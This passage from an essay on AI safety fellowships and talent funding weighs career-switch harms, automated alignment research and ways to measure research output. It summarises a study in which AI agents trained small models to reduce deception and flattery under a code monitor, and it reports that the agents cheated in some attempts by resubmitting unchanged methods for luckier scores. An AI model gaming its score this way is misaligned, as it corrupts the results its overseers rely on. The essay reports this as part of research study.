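Newcomers may also give up valuable work in other fields. A commenter on her post said they had met dozens of people with experience in fields such as public health who seemed under pressure to switch to AI, whatever their skills or interests. Someone else replied that they knew two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. They added that Kairos words its decision emails to encourage people who might do more good elsewhere to consider other options.

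80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It still thinks such harm is much rarer than success, since most programmes only prompt people to think about their careers, and people tend to notice advice that doesn't suit them. It admits that people who never join are hard to survey.

### When AI systems do the research

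Holton and Yagudin assumed that a field needs more people to keep growing. An AI system that does research weakens this assumption, because anyone who can pay for the computing power can run more copies of it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the clearest test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The automated researchers, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

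For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five safety tests. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate monitor checked their code before it ran.

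For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues pursued further also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a better method than the best human idea.

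The conditions favoured the agents. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could improve theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the safety score without failing the capability check, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that the strongest researchers at AI companies might have done better.

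An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and a researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

In a second experiment, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and they did about equally well in both. This suggests that experienced people add little to the choice of method once a problem has good tests. But people had decided which failures to study, and Chen and colleagues say the agents would have nothing to work towards if a failure had no test. When agents improved their score on only one test, the gains didn't generalise.

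Parallel work can also overlap. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also made an early attempt on a large model. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The unfinished version had received some alignment training beforehand, and nobody has tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

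All of this concerns failures that people already know how to measure. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is quickly automating the technical work, leaving a shortage of people who can turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which of them matter. He thinks AI is unlikely to replace that judgement within 18 months of March 2026, and he wants the field to stop funding people mainly for their ability to implement ideas.

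Suppose each project takes 400 hours of choosing the question and judging the results, and 1,600 hours of building and running experiments. If everyone works 2,000 hours a year, ten people doing the first kind of work and 40 doing the second can complete 50 projects a year. If AI takes over all the second kind of work, the ten can complete 50 projects without the 40. An eleventh person who can choose questions and judge results would then add five projects a year, while another person to build and run experiments would add none.

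If each AI-built project also takes 400 extra hours to check, the ten people can complete only 25 projects, and the field would benefit from training some of the builders as checkers. Researchers also often learn which questions are worth asking by building things under someone who already knows. If everyone stops hiring builders, fellowships may become one of the few places where people can learn this.

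The change may come more slowly than the study suggests. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) describes software its alignment team built to speed up its own research. The team found that the software didn't help researchers in a valuable way, though it did reveal some of the ways automated research fails. Automation may work best when a test can score every attempt, which would explain the different results, but Arcadia's tool may also have been worse.

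The mix of graduates a talent grant produces therefore matters more than it used to. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to run standard experiments could lose most of its value within a few years, while one that produces a few people with good judgement about research problems could become much more valuable.

### Measuring something other than headcount

A funder could count research outputs instead. Papers measure progress more directly than jobs do, but counting them misses a lot of work in this field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that peer-reviewed publication can't keep up, and that the time it takes to write a paper deters researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Paper counts will also get harder to interpret as AI makes papers easier to produce. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods as short papers, most of which nobody would consider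 research contributions.

For some problems, a funder can measure progress directly. Chen and colleagues report what fraction of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closes. If a fellowship's alumni close half the gap on deception, that result is a better measure of their progress than the number of years they spent on it. But this only works for failures with good tests, and judging alumni by test scores would push them away from problems that nobody can measure yet.

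Organisations founded are easy to count and can matter a great deal. The list of jobs in Holton and Yagudin's assessment includes at least 13 AI Safety Camp alumni who founded eight organisations between them. It doesn't show how many of the eight would have existed without the camp, and MATS also claims one of them, Apollo Research. Organisations also differ in size. More than half of the technical groups in McAleese's table have five or fewer full-time staff, while the UK's AI Security Institute has 50. Size doesn't measure value either, since ARC is valuable with only four staff.

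Money that a project raises after the camp is a weak sign that others see promise in it. Follow-on projects attracted about $600,000 in outside grants, with a median first grant of $20,000. That total, spread over several years of camps, would pay for only a handful of researcher-years at ordinary salaries.

Expert review of research agendas is the closest measure of whether the work will help. The blind panel already described for fellows' research could also rate their agendas, but its scores would depend on who sat on it. Some of the people who commented on *PSA* would give a high score to work on making current models honest, while others would consider it almost irrelevant to superintelligence. Averaging their scores would give a middling number that neither group believes. Reporting each group's scores separately would be more useful, because a funder could see whether a grant looks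 good on both views or only one.
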